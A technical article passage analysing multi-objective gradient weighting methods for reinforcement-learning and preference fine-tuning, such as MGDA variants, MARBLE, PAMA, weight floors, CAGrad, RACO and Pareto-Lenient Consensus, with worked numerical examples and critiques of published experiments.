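For language models, the shortcut is exact only on the first update after sampling. After that, PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing a response once its probability has risen beyond a limit, but they continue to discourage one with a negative advantage. Suppose a response has passed that limit and has advantages of 1 and −1 on two equally weighted rewards. Combining separate gradients leaves half of the second reward's gradient, while the combined advantage is 0 and gives no gradient. Fang and colleagues keep a separate clipped objective for every reward, which preserves the second reward's gradient in such cases but requires computing each gradient separately.

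Zhao and colleagues keep the KL penalty out of the solver because it controls how far the model may move, not which quality to improve. A more basic reason is that the penalty's gradient is zero at the start of training, when the model equals the reference. A solver that treated the penalty as a sixth objective would give it all the weight, and training would never begin. But adding the penalty afterwards means the total update may no longer improve every reward.

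### Do silent rewards get too much weight or too little?

Zhao and colleagues report that when no image in a batch satisfies a specialist check, the solver may give that reward a weight near zero. Reusing that weight then suppresses the reward for the whole interval. This seems to contradict the calculations above, in which a silent reward gets all the weight or a large share of it.

The form of the loss offers a possible explanation. At an advantage of zero, r is ½, and the loss for an image simplifies to

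‖v_old − v‖² + β²‖v_θ − v_old‖²,

where v_θ is the prediction of the model in training, v_old that of a reference copy, v the target and β here a constant of the method. The first term doesn't depend on the parameters. The second pulls the model towards the copy, so a silent reward has a non-zero gradient once the model has moved away from it. All the other rewards' gradients contain the same pull. If it is strong enough, an update that serves the other rewards already serves the silent one, whose weight then falls to zero. With four active rewards whose gradients are perpendicular apart from the shared pull, this happens once each has a cosine of at least 1/3 with it.

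Zhao and colleagues say silent batches are most common early in training, when the pull is weak, so the explanation may be incomplete. They do not report the weights for silent batches separately. Over the whole run, the smoothed weight of GenEval often rose to about 0.3, above the equal share of 0.2, while that of HPSv2 mostly stayed below 0.2. They relate this to GenEval being harder to improve. But the solver uses only the angles between unit gradients. The HPSv2 gradient probably points in a similar direction to those of the other two general rewards, which would lower its weight regardless of how hard HPSv2 is to improve.

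Smoothing limits how far a bad solution can move a weight in either direction. If a reward has a smoothed weight of 0.2 and the new solution gives it 0, the weight falls only to 0.14. If the new solution gives it 1, the weight rises to 0.44, which is still too high for a reward without a signal.

### MARBLE's tests of normalisation, interval and decay

Without normalisation, training failed outright. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to weights that reflected differences in scale and became degenerate or unstable. The other tests produced usable models (higher is better in every column):

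| Setting | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval 10, decay 0.7 (default) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |
| Interval 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 22.51 | 0.280 | 0.350 |
| Interval 20 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 21.97 | 0.277 | 0.332 |
| New weights at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 |
| Decay 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 21.52 | 0.261 | 0.292 |
| Decay 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 21.76 | 0.266 | 0.312 |
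| Decay 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 22.02 | 0.276 | 0.340 |
| Decay 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 22.14 | 0.272 | 0.342 |

A second table in the paper gives the default setting a PickScore of 22.62, not 22.83, so the difference between intervals of 5 and 10 may be noise. The decay has a much larger effect. At a decay of 0.1 there is almost no smoothing, and one unlucky batch determines the weights for the next ten steps. OCR then falls from 0.96 to 0.80, which is worse than with new weights at every step, so reusing weights without smoothing seems to be a poor choice.

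Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak results from recomputing the weights at every step to noise from single batches. They also report that doing so could cause visual artefacts late in training, even while average scores rose. However, their comparison can't separate the effect of noise from that of gradient normalisation. When the weights are recomputed at every step, the update always uses normalised gradients, whereas under the default setting nine steps out of ten use the original ones.

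Training ran at 0.97 times the speed of a weighted sum, and at 0.56 times without reuse. A step with five separate gradients therefore took about 1.8 times as long as an ordinary one. That is far less than the number of backward passes would suggest, presumably because generating and scoring images takes much of the time. With one such step in ten, the speed should be about 0.93, slightly lower than the observed 0.97. Memory rose from 59 to 67 gigabytes per processor.

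### Normalised weights on raw gradients

Unlike PSMGD, MARBLE computes its weights from unit-length gradients but applies those weights to the original gradients on nine steps out of ten. The update may then make a reward worse, as with MGDA-Decoupled.

With two rewards, the normalised weights are always one half, so those nine steps are identical to training with equal fixed weights. In the running example, with g_1 = (10, 0) and g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), each of these steps lowers reward 2 by 2.5. The tenth step multiplies the direction (0.2, 0.4) by the average gradient length, 5.5, and raises reward 2 by 1.1. If the gradients stay the same, reward 2 loses about 21 over the ten steps. Standardising each reward's advantages separately usually makes the gradient lengths less unequal than this, but not equal.

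Zhao and colleagues measured how well the update agrees with each reward, and the worst-aligned reward had an average cosine of 0.37. They measured this over five batches with the full procedure and did not include the steps that reused weights.

They argue that applying the weights to normalised gradients on every step would require the length of every gradient, and so the backward passes that reusing the weights is meant to avoid. A developer could approximate this with less computation by storing the lengths from the last full solve, dividing each weight by the corresponding length and rescaling the weights to sum to one. Each step would still need only one backward pass, and the lengths would be no more out of date than the weights.

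### Replacing the gradients with a bound

Other shortcuts change the min-norm problem itself. Sener and Koltun saved most of their training time with one called MGDA-UB, for "upper bound". It suits a network whose shared layers produce a representation Z that feeds a separate output module for each task. By the chain rule, each task's gradient with respect to the shared parameters is its gradient with respect to Z multiplied by the derivative of Z with respect to those parameters. The length of a weighted combination of the shared-parameter gradients is therefore at most the length of the same combination of the Z gradients, times a factor that does not depend on the weights. MGDA-UB drops the factor and minimises the rest. One backward pass gives the gradients with respect to Z for all tasks.

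Sener and Koltun state that under mild assumptions the resulting update either is zero at a Pareto stationary point or improves every task. The main assumption is that the derivative of Z has full rank, so it doesn't collapse any direction. A small example satisfies this assumption but contradicts the claim that the update improves every task. Let Z have the coordinates θ_1 and θ_2 − 2θ_1, and let each coordinate be the loss of one task. In terms of Z the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so MGDA-UB gives them equal weights. In terms of the parameters they are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), and their average is (−0.5, 0.5). Progress on task 1 is therefore −0.5, which means the update makes task 1 worse. Gradients that are perpendicular at Z can conflict in the parameters, and the bound discards the information about that conflict.

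He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning with a method called PAMA, which needs no gradients at all to choose the weights. They apply the chain rule to the probability π of a response. In PPO, the gradient for reward i is its advantage A_i times a vector that is the same for every reward, or zero once the probability has passed the clipping limit. Hence, apart from clipping,

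‖α_1 g_1 + … + α_m g_m‖² ≤ (α_1 A_1 + … + α_m A_m)² × ‖∇π/π_ref‖².

The last factor does not depend on the weights, so PAMA minimises the bracket. A weighted average of the advantages can take any value between the smallest and the largest, and the best choice is the value closest to zero. PAMA has already set all negative advantages to zero, so that value is always the smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 2 and 0.3 gets a combined advantage of 0.3. One with advantages of 2 and −0.5 gets 0 and has no effect on training.

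For a single response the bound is tight, because all its per-reward gradients lie along one line. The derivation omits the average over responses, however, so it does not cover a batch. Suppose two responses have perpendicular gradients of length 1, the first with advantages of 2 and 0 on the two rewards, the second with 0 and 2. If PAMA treats each response separately, both contribute 0 to the update and the model does not move, although equal weights on the two rewards would improve both. If it uses averages over the batch, the inequality fails, because reward 1 has an average advantage of 1 and the average of the two vectors has a length of 0.71, but the gradient of reward 1 has a length of 1. The proof that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point therefore does not apply to ordinary batches.

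He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with a baseline they call MGDA-UB. Each experiment included a reward for longer text.

| Model and reward | "MGDA-UB" | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters), positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters), harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
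| LLaMA-2, length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA scored best on both rewards, and the training curves cover eight random seeds. On LLaMA-2, it had the highest harmlessness but the lowest length reward, about a third of the baseline's, yet the paper describes this result as success on both. The experiments on the larger models used a single seed.

The baseline also differs from Sener and Koltun's method in choosing weights from the advantages rather than the gradients. PAMA does this too, but it first removes the negative advantages, which the baseline keeps. When a response has advantages of opposite sign, the baseline's weights make them cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from that response. The baseline's poor scores are therefore not evidence against MGDA with real gradients.

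### Which cost matters

He and Maghsudi justify PAMA by the number of operations it saves. With 10 rewards and 10 billion parameters, computing the inner products between gradients takes about 10¹² operations, while PAMA's formula takes about 10. But a training step needs roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so a batch of 10,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁴, or about 600 times as many as the inner products. The extra backward passes and the memory for the gradients matter more than the inner products.

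For a model with 7 billion parameters, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the memory per reward at two bytes per number is roughly:

| What the method stores for each reward | Memory | What the weights ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient (MGDA) | 14 GB | Nothing |
| Tracked gradient (MoCo), kept throughout training | 14 GB | Nothing, but the estimate lags behind |
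| Gradient of the output layer | 0.26 GB | All earlier layers |
| Gradient with respect to the last hidden states of 10,000 tokens (as in MGDA-UB) | 0.08 GB | How the parameters produce those states |
| Gradient of small adapters with 40 million parameters | 0.08 GB | Nothing, if only the adapters are trained |
| Advantages (PAMA) | Under 0.001 GB | The angles between gradients |

In LoRA, developers freeze a model and train matrices, called adapters, that they add to it. Zhao and colleagues trained only adapters, which helps explain why MARBLE could store five gradients with so little extra memory. A developer who already uses LoRA can compute exact min-norm weights with about the same memory as the approximation through hidden states. The separate backward passes still take time, but solving for the weights only every ten steps removes most of that extra time.

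## Minimum weights and anchors to chosen weights

Rescaling and smoothing affect the weights indirectly. A developer can also restrict the weights themselves, either by setting a minimum weight for each reward or by starting from chosen weights and allowing limited corrections. Both approaches keep training going when one reward is nearly optimised, but the update may then make a reward worse.

### A floor under every weight

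A weight floor changes only the lower limit in the min-norm problem. With m rewards and a floor ε between 0 and 1/m, the solver has to

minimise ‖α_1 g_1 + … + α_m g_m‖², with every α_i ≥ ε and α_1 + … + α_m = 1.

The minimum weights use up mε of the total, which leaves 1 − mε for the solver to distribute. Each weight is therefore α_i = ε + (1 − mε)β_i, where the β_i are non-negative and sum to one. If ḡ is the plain average of the gradients, the update is

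d = mε ḡ + (1 − mε)(β_1 g_1 + … + β_m g_m).

With m rewards and a minimum weight of ε on each, a share mε of the update is always the plain average of the reward gradients, and the weights for the rest adapt. Setting ε = 0 gives MGDA, and ε = 1/m gives equal fixed weights. With four rewards and a minimum weight of 0.05, the average makes up a fifth of the update.

The β_i generally differ from the plain MGDA weights because they minimise the norm of the whole combined gradient, including the fixed part. An existing MGDA solver can find them if the developer first replaces each g_i with mε ḡ + (1 − mε)g_i.

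With two rewards, clipping the plain MGDA weights to the range from ε to 1 − ε gives the exact answer, for the same reason that clipping to 0 and 1 does. With three or more rewards, clipping and then rescaling the other weights only approximates it. For example, the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0) have plain weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With a floor of 0.1, clipping and rescaling gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the first two rewards progress at 0.75 and 0.45. The exact weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the first two rewards both progress at 0.6.

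The floor also weakens MGDA's guarantee. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) proves the plain version with Lagrange multipliers, and the same calculation with a lower limit of ε shows that there is a common rate ν with

d·g_i ≥ ν for every i, with equality wherever α_i > ε.

In plain MGDA, ν equals ‖d‖² and is never negative. With a floor on the weights, ν can be negative, and when it is, every reward whose weight is above the floor gets worse. A reward whose weight is at the floor does at least as well as those rewards, but it may get worse too.

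### What the floor gains and what it costs

In the running example, with g_1 = (10, 0) and g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), progress on reward 1 is 106α_1 − 6 and progress on reward 2 is 1 − 7α_1. Plain MGDA sets α_1 to 0.062, so any higher floor determines α_1:

| Floor | α_1 | Share of plain average in the update | Progress on reward 1 | Progress on reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain MGDA) | 0.062 | 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
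| 0.05 | 0.062 | 10% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 15.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 0.5 | 100% | 47.0 | −2.5 |

A floor of 0.1 makes reward 1 improve eight times as fast but roughly halves progress on reward 2. A floor of 0.2 lowers reward 2. Both rewards improve only while α_1 is below 1/7 (about 0.143).

That limit moves during training. For two conflicting gradients, the reward with the shorter one improves only while α_1/(1 − α_1) is below ‖g_2‖/(‖g_1‖|c|), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. The limit therefore falls as reward 2 approaches its optimum, and a floor that was safe at the start stops being safe. This is the effect of a floor of 0.1 as g_2 shrinks without turning:

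| Length of g_2 | Plain MGDA: progress on each reward | Floor 0.1: progress on reward 1 | Floor 0.1: progress on reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.0063 | 9.5 | −0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.000064 | 9.9 | −0.0059 |

Most developers would probably accept the trade in the last two rows, where reward 1 gains far more than reward 2 loses (if the units are comparable). The loss is also self-limiting, because reward 2's gradient normally grows as reward 2 gets worse. If g_1 and the angle stay the same, reward 2 stops getting worse once its gradient reaches a length of about 0.67.

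A floor also keeps MGDA from stalling on the circle in the toy problem. There g_2 is zero, so plain MGDA stops, but with a floor the update is εg_1, which moves the parameters along the circle towards the shared optimum. If one reward's gradient is zero in a batch, the model still trains on the others, although at a reduced rate. With a floor, training can stop only where a combination of the gradients with every weight at least ε is zero. For convex losses, such a point is Pareto optimal because all the weights are positive.

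The floor limits how one-sided the final compromise can be, but where training stops within the allowed range still depends on where it starts. With the losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)² from the first section and a start at θ = −1, plain MGDA follows the shorter gradient and stops at θ = 0, where the first loss is at its minimum. With a floor of 0.2, training continues to θ = 0.2. With the same floor, it would stop at 0.8 if it started from θ = 2, and it would not move from any point between 0.2 and 0.8.

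The effect of a floor, like that of fixed weights, depends on the units of the rewards. If a developer multiplies the scores of reward 1 by ten, a floor of 0.1 changes the progress on reward 2 from 0.3 to −5.1. Normalising the gradients first avoids this, but with two rewards both weights are then always one half, so a floor has no effect. With three or more rewards, a floor can change the weights, though perhaps not usefully. For the unit gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1)/3, a floor of 0.1 raises the third weight from 0 to 0.1. This increases the third reward's share of its possible gain from 94% to 96%, while the other two stay at 71%.

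A penalty on unequal weights is a softer alternative. *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* adds (ρ/2)(α_1² + … + α_m²) to half the squared length of the update. In the running example this gives α_1 = (7 + ρ)/(113 + 2ρ), which is 0.128 for ρ = 10 and 0.34 for ρ = 100. The same ρ has a stronger effect when the gradients are shorter. If both gradients become ten times shorter, ρ = 10 has the effect that ρ = 1,000 had before, and the weights are almost equal.

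### Protecting one main reward

A developer with one main goal can set a floor for that reward alone. If reward 1 is the main one, the only change to plain MGDA is the condition α_1 ≥ ε, and the update is

d = εg_1 + (1 − ε)(β_1 g_1 + … + β_m g_m).

With ε = 1 this is training on the main reward alone.

Under this condition, progress on the main reward is at least ‖d‖². If its weight is above the floor, the solution is the same as plain MGDA's. If its weight is at the floor, the main reward improves at least as fast as every other reward with a positive weight. Since ‖d‖² is the weighted average of the rewards' rates of improvement, the main reward's rate cannot be below it. The secondary rewards have no such guarantee. In the running example, a floor of 0.2 for reward 1 alone has the same effect as a floor of 0.2 for both, so reward 2 gets worse.

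For a mathematics model, a minimum weight on correctness would keep a format check from halting training once nearly every response passes it. It would not help when all answers in a batch are correct, because correctness then provides no gradient and stops training on the secondary rewards. Preventing that requires minimum weights on the secondary rewards too.

Varam and AlHajri encounter the same problem with Priority-Constrained Descent, their method for one main objective and several secondary ones. When its parameter τ is above zero, the method computes a direction that improves every secondary objective that still has a gradient. However, it then rescales the step, and the step length falls to zero when the main objective's gradient vanishes.

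### How much evidence there is for floors

There appear to be no published measurements of the effect of setting a minimum on min-norm weights in language-model fine-tuning, so the case for one rests on the algebra above. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) runs MGDA on top of GRPO and requires only that the weights be non-negative and sum to one. Vári-Kakas and colleagues require only the same two conditions for DPO.

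*XDoGE* (2025) sets a minimum on a different kind of weight, the share of each language in a language model's training data. Without the minimum, some shares dropped to almost zero soon after training began. The small model that determined the shares was then trained on too little text in those languages for their shares to recover. Plain MGDA does not have this problem because it computes new weights from the current gradients at every step, so a weight can rise from zero immediately.

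The argument applies better to methods that multiply the old weights by a factor. *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi, 2026) proposes one with an optional floor. At each step, the method raises the relative weight of the losses that the current update helps least or harms. It then sets any weight below the floor to the floor and rescales the others. For a given limit on the gradients' size, the paper's bound on the distance from Pareto stationarity is the same for any floor up to equal weights, so convergence theory of this kind does not help in choosing a floor.

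They also tested floors on images that each contain two handwritten digits, with one loss per digit and three random seeds:

| Floor | Average accuracy | Distance from the min-norm solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.54% | 0.90 |
| 0.48 | 90.54% | 0.90 |
| 0.49 | 90.73% | 1.17 |
| 0.495 | 91.11% | 1.22 |
| 0.4975 | 90.96% | 1.65 |

The weights stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 even without a floor, so the experiment doesn't show whether a floor corrects lopsided weights. It does show that the method's accuracy didn't come from staying close to the min-norm solution. Chayti and colleagues similarly do not credit adaptive weighting for their method's lead over the baselines in this test.

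### Limits on weights that follow the scores

Some methods for language models put limits on adaptive weights but do not use gradients to choose them. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers by writing out a discussion among several evaluators. It uses four rewards, for the correctness of the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. The training algorithm standardises each reward's advantages separately and then adds them with adaptive weights.

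Each reward k has a target score. At regular intervals, the method compares the target with the average score in the current batch and computes

proposed weight = w_k × (1 + a × gap),

where the gap is the target minus the average. The factor a is larger when the score is below the target, so weights rise faster than they fall. The method then clips the proposed weight to a range set for that reward and averages the result with the old weight. For example, with a weight of 0.25, a gap of 0.4 and a = 0.5, the proposed weight is 0.30. If the range allows at most 0.28 and the old weight counts for 90% of the average, the new weight is 0.253. Because both numbers in the average lie within the range, the new weight does too.

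This moves weight in the opposite direction from plain MGDA. In JudgePanel, format compliance levelled off after about 50 steps, after which its weight should fall and the weight on rewards still below their targets should rise.

The minimum weight has little effect while every response passes the format check, because the standardised advantages are then zero whatever the weight. If some responses start to fail again, the minimum ensures that training can still penalise them. Qian and colleagues report that adaptive weights outperformed fixed ones, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the limits. The method also does not guarantee that any reward improves, because it ignores the angles between the gradients.

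### CAGrad: the average plus a correction

CAGrad, short for conflict-averse gradient descent, dates from 2021 and anchors the update itself. It starts from the average gradient ḡ and looks nearby for the update that most improves the worst-off reward. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, set out, it solves

maximise over d the smallest of d·g_1, …, d·g_m, with ‖d − ḡ‖ ≤ c‖ḡ‖.

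The constant c, at least 0 and below 1, determines how far the update may move from the average. (This c is unrelated to the cosine above.) The solution is

d = ḡ + c‖ḡ‖ q/‖q‖, with q = p_1 g_1 + … + p_m g_m,

where the correction weights p_i are non-negative, sum to one and minimise q·ḡ + c‖ḡ‖‖q‖. For any given q, that expression is the largest value q·d can take within the allowed distance. It is therefore an upper limit on progress for the worst-off reward, and the best choice of p gives the lowest such limit, as in the dual of the min-norm problem.

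The total coefficient of g_i in the update is 1/m + c‖ḡ‖p_i/‖q‖. The second term can't be negative, so no reward falls below its share in the average. The coefficients now add up to more than one, however, and rescaling them to sum to one can reduce a reward's share:

| c | Coefficient of g_1 | Coefficient of g_2 | α_1 after rescaling | Progress on reward 1 | Progress on reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
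| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47.0 | −2.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.39 | 0.17 | 35.7 | −0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 0.13 | 30.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.27 | 0.10 | 24.4 | 1.27 |

These figures are for the running example, where the whole correction goes to reward 2. Both rewards improve only if c is above 0.53. After rescaling, CAGrad acts like a minimum weight that changes with the gradients, so the guaranteed minimum of 1/m does not mean a reward has half the influence on the direction.

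For any gradients, d·ḡ is at least (1 − c)‖ḡ‖², so a small enough step lowers the average loss unless ḡ is zero. The update is also at least (1 − c) times as long as the average gradient, so a nearly finished reward can't shrink the update to zero, as it can under plain MGDA.

### RACO: chosen weights and clipped corrections

Chen, Li and their co-authors adapt CAGrad to DPO in a method called RACO. The developer chooses weights w_i that sum to one, and at every step RACO does the following:

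1. Compute the gradient of each DPO loss on a batch, and their weighted sum g_0 = w_1 g_1 + … + w_m g_m.
2. Find the correction weights p_i as in CAGrad, with g_0 in place of the average.
3. Reduce any p_i that is larger than w_i to w_i.
4. Combine the gradients with these clipped weights, rescale the result to length c‖g_0‖ and add it to g_0.

Step 3 is new. According to Chen and colleagues, CAGrad can overcorrect in favour of the objective the developer cares about less, particularly when gradients are noisy and the chosen weights are unequal.

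A small example with unit gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), chosen weights of 0.65 and 0.35 and c = 0.8 shows the effect:

| Update | Correction weights | Progress on reward 1 | Progress on reward 2 | Progress on the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum alone | None | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| With CAGrad's correction | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| With RACO's clipped correction | 0.29 and 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

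The weighted sum alone makes reward 2 slightly worse. CAGrad's correction improves both rewards equally, and clipping moves some of the gain back to reward 1. (The corrected updates are also longer, which explains part of the increase in the last column.)

Chen and colleagues write that clipping keeps the correction from giving any objective more than its chosen importance. The rescaling in step 4 partly undoes this, because it preserves only the ratio between the clipped weights. In the example that ratio is 0.29 to 0.35, so reward 2 accounts for 55% of the correction although its chosen weight is 35%. If the correction weights are 0 and 1, clipping changes them to 0 and 0.35, and rescaling restores the original correction.

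This case can be common. With two gradients of equal length and chosen weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the whole correction goes to the less-preferred reward whenever c is 0.6 or less, unless the gradients point the same way. RACO used c = 0.4 for its Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, so any benefit of clipping at those weights must come from steps where the gradients differed in length. This fits the paper's explanation that large imbalances in length cause the over-correction.

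### What RACO's convergence result guarantees

For smooth losses and a sufficiently small step size η, Chen and colleagues prove that every limit point of RACO is a stationary point of the weighted loss L_w = w_1 L_1 + … + w_m L_m. Such a point is also Pareto stationary. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient of L_w so far is at most

2L_w(start) / (η(1 − c²)T).

To prove the bound, let u be the unit vector along the correction and ρ the cosine of the angle between u and g_0. To first order, the update lowers L_w by ‖g_0‖²(1 + cρ) per unit of step size. If η is no larger than the inverse of the curvature limit, curvature cancels at most ½‖g_0‖²(1 + c² + 2cρ) of this decrease. The ρ terms cancel when we subtract, leaving ½‖g_0‖²(1 − c²). Each step therefore lowers L_w by at least η times this amount, and summing over the steps gives the bound.

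The bound does not depend on ρ, so it would also hold for a correction in any direction, even a random one. The result guarantees that the correction does no lasting damage to convergence on the weighted loss, but not that it helps. The bound is weaker than the one for the weighted sum alone by a factor of 1/(1 − c²), which is 1.2 for c = 0.4 and 2.8 for c = 0.8. It also does not account for noise from sampled batches.

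RACO and fixed weighting therefore aim at stationary points of the same loss. A language model's loss has many such points, and training usually ends before reaching one, so the two methods can still produce different models.

A second theorem states that, for two objectives, clipping never reduces, and often increases, the guaranteed fall in L_w at each step. Chen and colleagues call this acceleration, but it applies only to the weighted loss. In the table above, clipping raises weighted progress from 0.34 to 0.43 but lowers progress on reward 2 from 0.34 to 0.21.

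### RACO on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. Annotators preferred the longer summary in 60% of the dataset's 92,858 pairs, so the two objectives conflicted.

With unequal weights, the baselines generally improved the objective with the larger weight and made the other worse, while RACO improved both. On Llama 3.1 8B with a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Across five weight settings, RACO had the best trade-offs on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. These scores measure how strongly the model prefers the right summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. When the objectives were quality and faithfulness, separate judge models scored newly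 generated summaries, and RACO again had the better trade-offs.

The other task was to balance helpfulness and harmlessness on the BeaverTails dataset. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of each baseline, with instructions to put harmlessness first. The table gives the lower and the higher of RACO's two win rates:

| Helpfulness weight | Qwen 3 4B, instruction-tuned | Qwen 3 4B, base | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 3 4B, base |
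|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% and 59.0% | 49.4% and 64.5% | 47.0% and 48.8% | 59.0% and 71.1% |
| 0.8 | 53.0% and 66.3% | 53.6% and 54.2% | 54.8% and 63.9% | 70.5% and 76.5% |

With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, RACO won fewer than half of its comparisons against both baselines on the instruction-tuned Gemma model (47.6% and 45.8%), and against one of them on the base Qwen model (43.4%). Chen and colleagues explain that at these weights RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, a trade this judge does not favour.

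All the percentages are multiples of 1/166, so each probably comes from 166 comparisons and has a standard error of about 4 points. With that error, eight of the sixteen win rates in the table are clearly above 50% and none is clearly below. This is reasonable evidence that RACO is at least as good as the baselines on this task and better on the base Gemma model.

In an ablation on the summarisation task, clipping improved the margins on both objectives with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but made less difference at equal weights. The constant c needs tuning for each model. The experiments used 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the two base models. On Qwen 3, values between 0.35 and 0.45 gave similar results.

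### Anchoring the outcome instead of the weights

A chosen weight sets a reward's influence on the update, but it doesn't directly set the result a developer wants. *PMGDA* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2024) therefore lets the developer express a preference about the losses themselves, as either a ratio between them or a permitted range for each. While the model violates this condition, the method moves towards satisfying it and tries not to raise the losses much. Once the condition holds, the method looks for a direction that lowers every loss and leaves the condition unchanged to first order.

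With losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)² and a required ratio of 4 to 1, the method would aim for θ = 2/3. Here a larger preference number allows a larger loss, the reverse of its meaning in a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems, multi-task learning and multi-objective reinforcement learning. In language-model training, a developer would also have to know which ratios or ranges are achievable, which is rarely obvious from reward scores.

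### Pareto-Lenient Consensus: accepting losses on some rewards

A minimum weight protects a reward's influence, whereas Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, reduce that influence when the reward conflicts with a change that would improve the others. They argue that methods which require every reward to improve produce poor compromises, because reaching a better model may require a temporary loss on one reward.

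Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC) works on per-token advantages rather than on gradients. If reward k has a negative advantage, PLC computes the surplus S, a weighted sum of the other rewards' advantages. When S is positive, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by 2σ(−S), where σ is the logistic function. A temperature controls how sharply this factor falls as S grows. PLC then sums the advantages using the developer's chosen weights and trains with PPO.

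Suppose two rewards have equal weights, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the temperature is 1. The plain weighted sum is zero, so the token has no effect on training. PLC multiplies the −1 by 0.54, which raises the total to 0.23 and makes the token more likely. With advantages of 1 and −3, the total rises from −1 to −0.31, so training still discourages the token, but less strongly. If the other rewards' surplus is very large, the negative advantage has almost no effect on the total. PAMA ignores all negative advantages.

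This rule does not ensure that the loss is temporary, because PLC's factor depends only on the current advantages and not on how much a reward has already lost. Tan and colleagues prove that training settles at what they call a Pareto consensus equilibrium, where the weighted gradients cancel and little surplus remains. With two rewards, that definition requires both gradients to be close to zero. No such point exists in the example with losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)². At θ = ½ the gradients cancel and the model is Pareto optimal, but a surplus remains because each reward could still gain at the other's expense. Under their definition, this point can count as a trap to escape. The convergence result therefore applies only if the conflict between the rewards largely disappears during training.

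In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 3.1 8B, PLC scored higher than GAPO on both:

| Measure | GAPO | PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, rated by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.18 | 5.71 |
| Harmlessness, rated by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.87 | 9.28 |
| Helpfulness, reward model | 1.72 | 1.93 |
| Harmlessness, reward model | −0.33 | 0.18 |

A model with 1 billion parameters gave similar results. The improvement over GAPO is consistent but small compared with the variation between prompts, which has a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 2 points on each measure. The comparison also omits the most informative baseline, a weighted sum of the same advantages that doesn't reduce the negative ones. Without it, it is unclear whether the gain comes from tolerating losses or from combining advantages instead of gradients.

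## What fixed reward weights can and cannot do

Fixed weights need only one backward pass, and the model continues to train after one of its rewards has nearly converged. Fixed weights cannot produce some compromises between rewards, but this probably matters little for large language models. A more practical problem is that they can also leave a reward under-optimised, because training tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to earn.

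### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

If every weight is positive, a model with the lowest weighted loss is Pareto optimal, since any model that dominated it would have a lower weighted loss. However, some Pareto optimal models do not minimise the weighted loss for any choice of weights.

Take one parameter θ and the losses

L_1 = 1 − exp(−(θ − 1)²), L_2 = 1 − exp(−(θ + 1)²).

L_1 is lowest at θ = 1 and L_2 at θ = −1. Every point from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal, since moving towards one minimum raises the other loss.

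| θ | L_1 | L_2 | Weighted loss (0.3 and 0.7) | Weighted loss (0.5 and 0.5) | Weighted loss (0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Whatever the weights, one of the two extremes has a weighted loss of at most 0.49, so the balanced model at θ = 0 never has the lowest weighted loss. Gradient descent does not settle there either. With equal weights the gradients cancel at θ = 0, but the weighted loss has a maximum there, so any small displacement leads training to about 0.96 or −0.96. MGDA stops wherever it starts between −1 and 1, so it keeps the balanced model if it starts there but does not move to it from other points.

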